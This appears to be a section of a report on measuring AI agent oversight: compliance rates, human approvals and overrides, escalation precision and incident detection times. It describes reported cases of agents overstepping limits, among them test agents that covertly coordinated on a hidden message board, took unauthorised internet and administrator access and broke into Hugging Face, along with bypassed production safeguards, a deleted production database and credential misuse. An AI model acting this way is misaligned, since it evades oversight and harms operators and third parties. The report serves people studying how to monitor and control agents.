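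### Comparing flagged sessions

Firms also want to know whether agents cause less harm under one control than under another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with manual approval, where a person accepts or rejects each request. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on the severity of harm, from 0 to 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

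The grading for explicit requests is a strength of the comparison because it separates an agent that exceeds its instructions from one that carries out a harmful instruction. The selection of sessions is a weakness because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and readers can't convert them to shares of all sessions without knowing how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The published rates would then mean about 6 harmful sessions under manual approval and 7 under auto mode.

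This is only an illustration, but flagging rates could easily differ because auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives the pipeline more actions to flag in each session. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so people who chose it may have had different habits and work. Anthropic drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and it published the comparison in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids the selection problem, though the dangerous commands in it were planted.

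### Comparing models in simulations

Simulated tasks let researchers compare two models in the same situation, but the results depend heavily on the situation. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install.

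OpenAI reported a difference in the opposite direction. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.06%), compared with 73 (0.13%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket. The flagged cases included an agent that used a service's credential to read Slack messages and another that altered a script to bypass a production safeguard. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

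The findings don't contradict each other, because a model can behave better in routine coding and worse in a security exercise. The tests also used different measures, with OpenAI counting flags and AISI looking at attacks. A firm could say that Astra misbehaves about half as often as Sol or that it misbehaves more often than earlier models, depending on which test it quoted. Neither result predicts how often an agent that issues refunds will misbehave.

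### Near-perfect scores on synthetic scenarios

Some developers report that their products detect almost every violation. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal et al., 2025) presents a system for governing agents at run time, developed mainly by staff in the model risk team at Barclays. It reports a detection rate of 99.81% over 1,033 synthetic scenarios, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools.

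Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the governance logs and graded the results. The graders saw no hidden labels, and MI9's own rules run without a language model. Even so, the score mainly shows that one Gemini model can recognise in a log the kind of violation another wrote into a scenario. It is weak evidence about real agents, whose violations aren't written to fit a category. The MI9 paper says that the system still needs validation in live production.

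The scenarios also differ from the violations a compliance rate counts. Of the 671 scenarios that contain an attack, 408 involve prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads), model inversion (extracting private data from a model) or data poisoning (corrupting the data a model uses). Only 111 involve unauthorised access or privilege escalation, the categories closest to an agent exceeding its limits.

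MI9 reports a false positive rate of 0.0121%, but its formula divides false alarms by all detections, whereas a false-alarm rate divides them by all acceptable actions. The invented retailer's monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but MI9's formula would give it a false positive rate of 400/560, or 71.4%. Rates reported for different products are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

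The figure is also suspiciously low. It equals one eighth divided by 1,033, which would fit one false alarm among eight detections in one scenario and none in the others. Real work contains many actions that look wrong but are acceptable, such as a large refund that a manager approved by telephone. A test that produces almost no false alarms probably includes few such actions.

MI9's results also show why detection and blocking need separate figures. The paper reports that the system detected almost all violation attempts but stopped only 57.8% of them as they happened, so about 42% took effect.

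### Harm that breaks no rule

Even a perfect monitor finds only breaches of the rules an organisation has written. Wang and colleagues describe a trading agent, cleared for small retail trades, that moves on to institutional trades worth millions without exceeding its original permissions. These trades count as compliant unless the organisation has thought to limit trade size.

Gradual changes can be even harder to write rules against. In another example, an agent that monitors trading for compliance problems starts to send fewer alerts, although its stated goal stays the same. No single missing alert breaks a rule. MI9 looks for such changes by comparing an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern when it pursues the same goal, and treats an unusual pattern as a reason to investigate, not as a violation. A firm that uses these comparisons should report them alongside the compliance rate,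 not as part of it, because a change in behaviour may be an improvement.

A sequence of steps can break a rule even when each step is allowed. An agent may be allowed to research a market, consult a client, assess the risk and carry out a trade, but the firm's rules require an independent approval between the analysis and the trade. MI9 follows such sequences with a finite-state machine, a program that tracks which stage a process has reached. For example, when an agent starts a bank transfer, the program moves to a stage called "pending approval". If no manager approves the transfer within 60 seconds, the program records a violation.

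Counting by action understates how often an agent breaks a rule about a sequence of steps. If an agent carries out 1,000 trades of four steps each and 50 trades lack the required approval, the violation rate is 5% by trade but only 1.25% by action. For such rules, the number of completed sequences is the better denominator.

Setting a boundary too wide also raises the compliance rate. Suppose 60 of the invented retailer's 200 violations were refunds above its £100 limit but no higher than £500. If the firm raises the limit to £500, violations fall to 140 and compliance rises from 99.80% to 99.86%, although the agents behave exactly as before.

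Very wide boundaries are common. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version allowed it to run any shell command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. Almost nothing an agent runs can violate such rules. Auto mode suspends these rules until the user switches to another mode.

The consequences can be severe. Ji and colleagues recount an incident at PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. An agent reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, the copy used for testing, deleted the production database and its backups. If the company's written limits didn't distinguish the test copy from the real one, the deletion wouldn't have lowered its compliance rate.

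Narrower boundaries also block some legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested software that works out which permissions a task needs and withholds the rest. It withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks with one classifier and 11% with another. Those tasks either fail or require asking the user for more access. If the agent tries to use the missing permission anyway, the log records a blocked violation even though the task required that permission.

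An organisation therefore needs to read its blocked attempts as well as count them. The retailer should reconsider its refund limit if the payment system blocks a £120 refund for a returned £120 coat, and examine the agent if the system blocks a refund to the wrong customer.

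## Measuring approvals and human overrides

Software controls stop only the actions their rules describe, so organisations also rely on people to reject, interrupt, correct or reverse what agents do. These interventions happen at different points in an agent's work, so each kind needs its own denominator, but many reports combine them into one override rate.

### Five rates and what each divides by

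| Rate | What it counts | What it divides by | The invented firm, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Approval requests that a person turns down | Approval requests that a person decided | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Correction | Approval requests that a person changes and then accepts | Approval requests that a person decided | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Interruption | Sessions in which a person stops a running agent | All sessions | 45 of 1,500 (3%) |
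| Reversal | Actions that a person undoes afterwards | Actions that took effect | 300 of 101,940 (0.3%) |
| Escalation | Tasks in which the agent stops to ask a person | All tasks | 225 of 4,500 (5%) |

Escalation belongs in the table because it also brings a person into the work, but it isn't an override. A firm that counts escalations as overrides will make its supervisors look stricter than they are.

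The invented firm's rejection and interruption rates are both 3%, but a rejection comes before anything has happened, while an interruption comes partway through, when some of the agent's actions have taken effect. The firm's override rate for the month would be 5% under IMDA's definition, which includes modifications, but 3% if it counted only rejections.

The firm should decide in advance how to count some cases. A request that expires because nobody looked at it was not rejected, so the firm should leave it out of the rejection rate and report it separately. If a supervisor accepts 30 refunds with one click, the firm should record 30 approvals and one decision. Reversals arrive late, because a customer may complain about a refund six weeks after the agent paid it. The firm should assign each reversal to the month of the original action and wait a fixed period before comparing months.

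An intervention may also fail to fix the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a checking tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. A firm that counted those flags as corrections would overstate how often its checks worked. Human overrides can fail in the same way, so each override record should note whether the action stopped or the damage was undone.

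### Two teams with the same rejection rate

The invented retailer's 3% rejection rate could come from very good reviewers or very poor ones. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 requests were bad, meaning that a well-informed reviewer with enough time would have turned them down. Here are two teams that could each have produced the same figure:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rejected | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
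| Bad requests rejected | 18 | 2 |
| Good requests rejected | 42 | 58 |
| Bad requests approved | 2 | 18 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Precision | 30% | 3.3% |

Team B does little better than chance. Someone who rejected 60 requests at random would catch 0.6 bad ones on average, and two or more about 12% of the time.

The rejection rate mixes three quantities together:

rejection rate = share of bad requests × catch rate + share of good requests × false-alarm rate

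Team A: 1% × 90% + 99% × 2.1% = 3%

Team B: 1% × 10% + 99% × 2.9% = 3%

The firm observes only the 3% rejection rate. It doesn't know how many requests were bad, how many of those the reviewers caught, or how often they rejected good ones, and many combinations of the three would produce the same rate.

The rejection rate can still expose poor review when bad requests are common, because reviewers can't catch more bad requests than they reject:

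highest possible catch rate = rejection rate / share of bad requests

If an audit found that 5% of 2,000 requests were bad, a team that rejected 60 requests could have caught at most 60 of the 100 bad ones, or 60%. When there are fewer bad requests than rejections, this limit exceeds 100% and is not useful.

### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic thinks most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve, but that a rate this high also suggests many users click through without reading.

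The 97% approval rate alone is not evidence for either explanation. If only 1% of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of careless approval, because most of them approved a planted dangerous command.

When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan covered 16 steps and each had a 3% chance of provoking an objection, independently of the others, users would object to at least one step in 39% of plans:

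1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous. The 39% is therefore evidence that people push back on plans, but not that they would notice a harmful one.

Both figures cover only the times the software prompted the user for approval. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The approval rate excludes commands that run this way. Anthropic also describes a safer way to avoid prompts, which is to isolate the agent's tools in a sandbox so that they can do little damage. The count therefore leaves out sandboxed users, who are well protected, along with unprotected users who have disabled every check.

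Removing approval prompts can change the rejection rate even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose the invented retailer's supervisors rejected 60 of 2,000 requests in a month, and none of the rejections were among the 1,000 routine requests. The firm then let agents handle routine requests without asking. If supervisors again rejected 60 of the remaining 1,000 requests the next month, the rate would double from 3% to 6%. A firm should therefore report the number of actions that skipped approval next to the rejection rate.

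### Why experienced users interrupt more often

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

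Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is more cautious. It describes the rise in interruptions as slight and notes that experienced users don't interrupt the agent in more than 90% of its turns.

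Other explanations also fit. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings lead beginners to approve each action. The experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who tried the product and gave up are missing from the high-session end of the curve.

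Turn length also affects comparisons of interruption rates. Suppose beginners' turns last 45 seconds and experienced users' turns last 90 seconds. If beginners interrupt 5% of their turns and experienced users interrupt 9%, beginners would interrupt 4 times per hour of agent work and experienced users 3.6 times. The rate would rise with experience when measured per turn but fall when measured per hour.

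Many interruptions have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, it found that users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. A firm that wants to use interruptions to measure safety has to record the reason for each one, or at least for a sample.

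Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more plausible that staff intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and which succeeded, and staff may also have come to trust the agent more than its improvement justified. Separating these explanations would require checking whether the mistakes that remained in December were as likely to prompt an intervention as those in August.

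### An experiment in which the bad requests are known

In deployment data, nobody knows which approvals were mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) avoided this problem by scripting the agent's actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

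Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set their own rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

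| Design in Yan's study | Requests shown to people | Overreaching requests among them | Overreaching requests people approved | Share of all overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every action (34 people) | 612 | 238 | 96 (40.3%) | 60% |
| A model refers some actions (44 people) | 440 | 308 | 142 (46.1%) | 54% |
| People write rules (35 people) | 381 | 199 | 133 (66.8%) | 40% |

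Writing rules gave the weakest protection, but the rules themselves caused little of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and "allow" rules let through 15. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, writing rules was still significantly less protective than deciding every action, but not significantly less protective than relying on the model's referrals.

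The 66.8% somewhat overstates the difference. People who had written "never" for private information didn't see requests to read their messages, so the denominator left out some of those most likely to refuse. Of all overreaching actions in this group, whether decided by a rule or a person, 60% went ahead, still well above the other two groups.

Not every approval was a mistake in the ordinary sense. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, which included calling the airport to confirm the flight. Almost everyone approved that call, and many people would be glad of it. Excluding it lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains. Participants also sometimes went against their own earlier wishes, approving 24 of 56 requests to take overreaching actions that they had previously said the assistant should never take.

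Yan's figures also show that the plain rejection rate can mislead. They imply that participants who decided every action rejected about 27% of all requests, and those who received the model's referrals rejected about 41%. The second group stopped a smaller share of the overreach despite its higher rejection rate. Its rate was higher because the model had already removed eight of the necessary actions from the requests that group saw.

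The study's participants received $10 for about 11 minutes of work, and the assistant had no access to their real money or messages, so they had less reason to be careful than they would at home. The approval rates are therefore more useful for comparing the designs than for predicting how often people approve overreach in real life. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which one protected them least.

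### Confidence and detection

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In a billing task, for example, the code failed to subtract refunds from the customer's total.

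Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but average confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether or not participants had fixed the defect. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 solutions that still contained a defect.

The participants made at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, but they checked a risk raised by the task's requirements in only 40. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, while two more fixes came about in other ways. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

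Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the defect). Most organisations can measure only the first two, using surveys of how reviewers feel and logs of how long a request stayed open or which files someone viewed.

Some of these signals are still useful. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Thoroughness ratings were more informative than confidence ratings, averaging 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. However, the ratings only helped to compare tasks done by the same person, since one person's 4 may be another's 3. The invented retailer could ask its supervisors how thoroughly they checked a refund and look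 for changes in each supervisor's answers, but it shouldn't use the answers to rank supervisors. The study covered short tasks with planted defects, so its detection rates may not carry over to other kinds of work.

### Judging each override, as hospitals do

Hospitals faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug allergies or dangerous combinations, and doctors often dismiss the warning and prescribe anyway. Hospitals call this an override, but in this report it is an exception. A high dismissal rate may mean that doctors ignore real dangers, or that the software warns about harmless things, such as an allergy to a drug the patient has since taken safely. To tell these apart, researchers reviewed individual cases and judged whether each override was appropriate.

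The closest equivalent for agents is a person dismissing a monitor's warning. The invented retailer's monitor flagged 560 actions in a month, of which 400 were acceptable. Staff who dismissed exactly those 400 would have dismissed 71% of the warnings, all correctly. Staff who dismissed 400 at random would have the same dismissal rate, so only judging each case would distinguish the two groups.

The same method works for approval requests, with some care:

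1. Draw cases from both the rejections and the approvals. Judging only the rejections would show that Team A was right 18 times out of 60 and Team B twice, but not how many bad requests each team let through.
2. Show the judge what the reviewer could see at the time, without the reviewer's decision or the outcome. Someone who knows that a refund turned out to be fraudulent will find the warning signs obvious.
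3. Write down in advance what makes a decision appropriate, and have two people judge some of the same cases.
4. Record the reason for each inappropriate decision, such as missing information, an unclear rule or haste.

Each result can then lead to a different remedy. If Team A's 42 unnecessary rejections came from a vague refund policy, the firm should clarify the policy. If Team B's reviewers approved 18 bad refunds because the screen didn't show the customer's email, better training wouldn't help much. Judging decisions this way takes time, so a firm with thousands of requests will have to sample the approvals, and small samples can leave a lot of uncertainty when bad requests are rare.

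### Escalation precision

When agents ask for help, the organisation needs to know whether they ask at the right moments. Escalation precision is the share of escalations that really needed a person, and a matching catch rate covers the tasks in which the agent should have asked:

escalation precision = escalations that needed a person / all escalations

escalation catch rate = escalations that needed a person / all tasks that needed a person

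The invented retailer's agents escalated 225 of 4,500 tasks, or 5%, but that rate doesn't show whether they escalated the right ones. Suppose a careful review finds that 90 of these escalations needed a person, and that the agents should have escalated another 60 tasks but went ahead. Escalation precision is then 90/225, or 40%, so supervisors handle 2.5 escalations for each one that needed them. The agents escalated 90 of the 150 tasks that needed a person, a catch rate of 60%.

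Deciding whether an escalation needed a person is difficult. One practical test is to have the agent record what it would have done without an answer. If a judge finds that action acceptable, the escalation wasn't necessary. Relying instead on whether the supervisor changed the agent's proposal can mislead the firm, because supervisors who approve everything would make every escalation look unnecessary. The firm might then tell its agents to ask less often, when the fault lay with the supervisors.

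The firm should count escalations that a rule requires, such as those in Mavračić's policy cards, separately from those the agent chooses to make. The precision of rule-based escalations reflects the quality of the rule, and low precision may be acceptable where a mistake could be severe. For example, a clinic may be right to require referrals for older patients with chest pain even if most turn out to be unnecessary.

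Data on agents that choose when to ask for human input cover how often and why they ask more than whether they needed to. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). Another 12% of stops were for missing passwords or access, and these are probably the easiest to justify because the agent can't continue otherwise. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

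Yan's experiment, in which a separate model decided which actions to refer to people, does allow the calculation. The model referred ten of the 18 actions, including all seven overreaching ones, so its precision was 70% and its catch rate 100%. When people decided every action, only 39% of the requests they saw were overreaching. But accurate referral didn't ensure good decisions, as people stopped 54% of the overreach with the model's help and 60% without it.

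### Whether stepping in when it matters is enough

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can read them, so reviewers fall back on quick habits. Because the agents do most of the work, reviewers also lose practice at it and know less about the state of the task. This leaves them least prepared for the rare failures where their intervention matters most. The argument extends an observation about industrial automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony in 1983.

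They add that the damage may reach the agents. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents will learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. On this view, a falling override rate may mean that reviewers are acquiescing more, not that agents are improving. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend less time on each request while still approving as many, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

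Anthropic is more optimistic. It argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It advises regulators not to require such approval, which it says would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its main evidence that users who auto-approve more are still paying attention is that they also interrupt more often.

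Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer approvals, with people's attention reserved for decisions that need it. The two sides disagree about whether people who no longer follow each step will notice when they need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the work is still under way. They accept that better explanations would help, but note that explanations can be wrong and can encourage people to agree.

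*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment with a new display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier test of the existing display, one participant believed the agent's log, which said it had added three items to a food order, although the cart contained only two. Users misled in this way have no reason to intervene, even if they can do so at any time.

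Visible failures make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed openly, but only 1 of 11 when a successful task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

The evidence for lasting harm to reviewers' skills is also limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on an early study of brain activity during essay writing, which is quite different from supervising an agent. The evidence that people miss errors while feeling confident is stronger. It is strong enough that an organisation that replaces approvals with intervention "when it matters" should have to show what share of its agents' bad actions people stop.

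The answer probably depends on the kind of work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because people can test and compare it before release. At the invented retailer, no test can show whether the customer wanted a refund.

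## Measuring how long incidents take to detect

People can reject or reverse an agent's action only if they know about it, and some failures run for weeks before anyone notices. Detection time is the date an incident was recognised minus the date it started, but organisations can choose different dates for both. The measure also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which tend to have the longest delays.

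### Five moments on the clock

Suppose the invented retailer's refund agent starts paying refunds to the wrong customers one Monday morning. The firm needs to record five times.

| Moment | Meaning | The invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent first causes harm or breaches its boundary | Monday 09:00 |
| First signal | Evidence of the problem reaches the firm | Monday 11:00: the monitor flags a refund |
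| Recognition | Someone responsible understands that this is an incident | Wednesday 10:00: a supervisor reads the flag |
| Containment | The agent can do no more harm of this kind | Wednesday 12:00: the supervisor suspends the agent |
| Disclosure | The firm tells the people affected, a regulator or the public | Friday 09:00 |

The retailer's detection time is 49 hours. The retailer could also report 2 hours, the time the monitor took to raise a flag, or 51 hours, the time until the agent stopped. The flag went unread for 47 of the 49 hours, so the retailer needs to get flags read sooner. A faster monitor would have saved at most 2 hours.

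Published figures also measure to different end points. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports dwell times from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Dwell time runs from an intruder's break-in until the victim learns of it, so it is close to detection time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives a figure for detection and response together. The survey of 202 IT and security leaders that SecureWorld described asked how quickly organisations could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action. In the retailer's case, the answer to both survey questions would be at least 51 hours. Software operations teams often track mean time to recovery, which runs until the service works again.

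Firms need written rules for when the interval starts and ends. It should start at the first harmful action or breach, even if investigators discover that action months later. If a firm measures from the first action it noticed instead, a less thorough investigation can produce a shorter detection time. For example, if an assistant pays the same customer forty times, the incident starts with the first payment, even though that payment looked normal on the day.

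Recognition should be the moment when someone with the authority to respond understands that the event is an incident. Legal reporting deadlines may depend on the same date. Alerts that nobody reads, or that someone reads and dismisses, don't count as recognition, but the record should include their dates.

The record should also state whether the first signal came from a monitor, a member of staff, or an outsider such as a customer. If outsiders keep finding incidents first, harm is reaching people outside the organisation before its own controls react. In that case, a short detection time may only reflect how quickly customers complain.

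### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. Both companies later published dates for the incident. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and Forlini's (2026) summary of Hugging Face's account, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

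| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents in a shared OpenAI system |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access they should not have; around this date an internal team observes both the messages and the access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared system |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
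| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 9 July | The attack that reaches Hugging Face begins |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
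| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face's own detection time was fairly short. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If it recognised the attack on Monday 13 July, the day the attack ended, it took two days from the first access to its production systems, or four days from the agents' first action on 9 July. The two-day figure is the better measure of Hugging Face's monitoring, because on 9 July the agents were working through another company's cloud platform, where Hugging Face could not observe them.

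The intrusion spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that some signals had not reached a responder until Monday.

OpenAI's clock is much harder to read because there are several candidates for each end. The next table counts the days between them.

| Possible start | Late-May observation | 27 June alert | 5 July incident | 19 July alert | 20 July link |
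|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised message, 12 May | about 14 | 46 | 54 | 68 | 69 |
| Unintended internet access, 26 May | about 0 | 32 | 40 | 54 | 55 |
| Administrator access, 26 June | – | 1 | 9 | 23 | 24 |
| Attack begins, 9 July | – | – | – | 10 | 11 |
| Hugging Face production access, 11 July | – | – | – | 8 | 9 |

OpenAI could accurately say that its monitoring caught the agents one day after they gained administrator access. Responders to the 27 June alert traced the activity to the test and to the agents' improvised message board. But they advised that the test could continue, so they had seen the evidence without recognising an incident.

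On 5 July, nine days after the agents gained administrator access, OpenAI recognised the compromise of its own shared system as an incident. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant that the agents were communicating. The tests resumed two days later.

The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, and nothing at the time pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore did not recognise the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, 11 days after it began and 9 days after the agents reached the production systems.

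For the wider failure, in which agents communicated and went online without permission, the detection time was 69 days if measured to 20 July. For about 55 of those days, someone at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. These could be counted as two incidents, since OpenAI's repairs in early July erased the first message board and the agents built another on 8 July, but the model behind most of the attack had trained while the first board existed. A report that gave only the 11 days would leave out the period when OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, a concession that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted.

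It's also hard to record who detected the attack. Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring, in which a language model sorts security alerts. It recognised the attack a week before OpenAI, which ran the agents. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert of 19 July, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the alert to the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation. A fair entry would be "monitor, with confirmation from an outsider".

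Containment also has several possible dates. OpenAI began to switch off the test on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Containment therefore took between less than a day and nine days after recognition, depending on the definition. Disclosure came three days after recognition for Hugging Face and one day after for OpenAI.

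Dates like these can change as investigators learn more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected the length of the campaign, which Dubach gives as roughly four and a half days. A detection time based on a first notice is provisional, so a firm should date each version it publishes.

### Other incidents with published dates

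Axios reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases went back to April and that the company disclosed them on 30 July. The Meta exposure that Srikumar and Nguyen mention was a separate event.

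| Incident | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal data exposure | Exposure begins, March | Meta catches it | 2 hours |
| Hugging Face's view of the July attack | Production access, 11 July | Hugging Face recognises it, about 13 July | 2 days |
| OpenAI's view of the July attack | Attack begins, 9 July | OpenAI connects its agents to it, 20 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | First breach, April | Anthropic discloses them, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

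The last row gives only an upper limit on the detection time for the earliest breach, because it includes the time Anthropic took to investigate and prepare its disclosure. Ranking the four companies by the final column would mean comparing three different intervals.

### Incidents that nobody has found yet

Incidents enter the record only once someone finds them. By the end of one quarter, the invented retailer has found twelve incidents that began in that quarter. Their detection times in days are:

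0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6, 9, 20, 30

The median, which is the middle of the ordered list, is 2 days. The mean is 75/12, or 6.25 days. Over the following months the firm finds five more incidents that began in the same quarter, with delays of 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150 days. It never detects three others.

| Incidents that began in the quarter | Number | Median | Mean | Found within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
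| Found by the end of the quarter | 12 | 2 days | 6.25 days | 75% |
| Found eventually | 17 | 6 days | 36.8 days | 53% |
| All, including those never found | 20 | 14.5 days | no finite value | 45% |

The first row is too favourable, even though the firm computed it correctly. An incident that began ten days before the end of the quarter could appear there only if the firm found it within ten days. Incidents found after the quarter ends appear only in later reports, so the latest figure always leans towards short delays.

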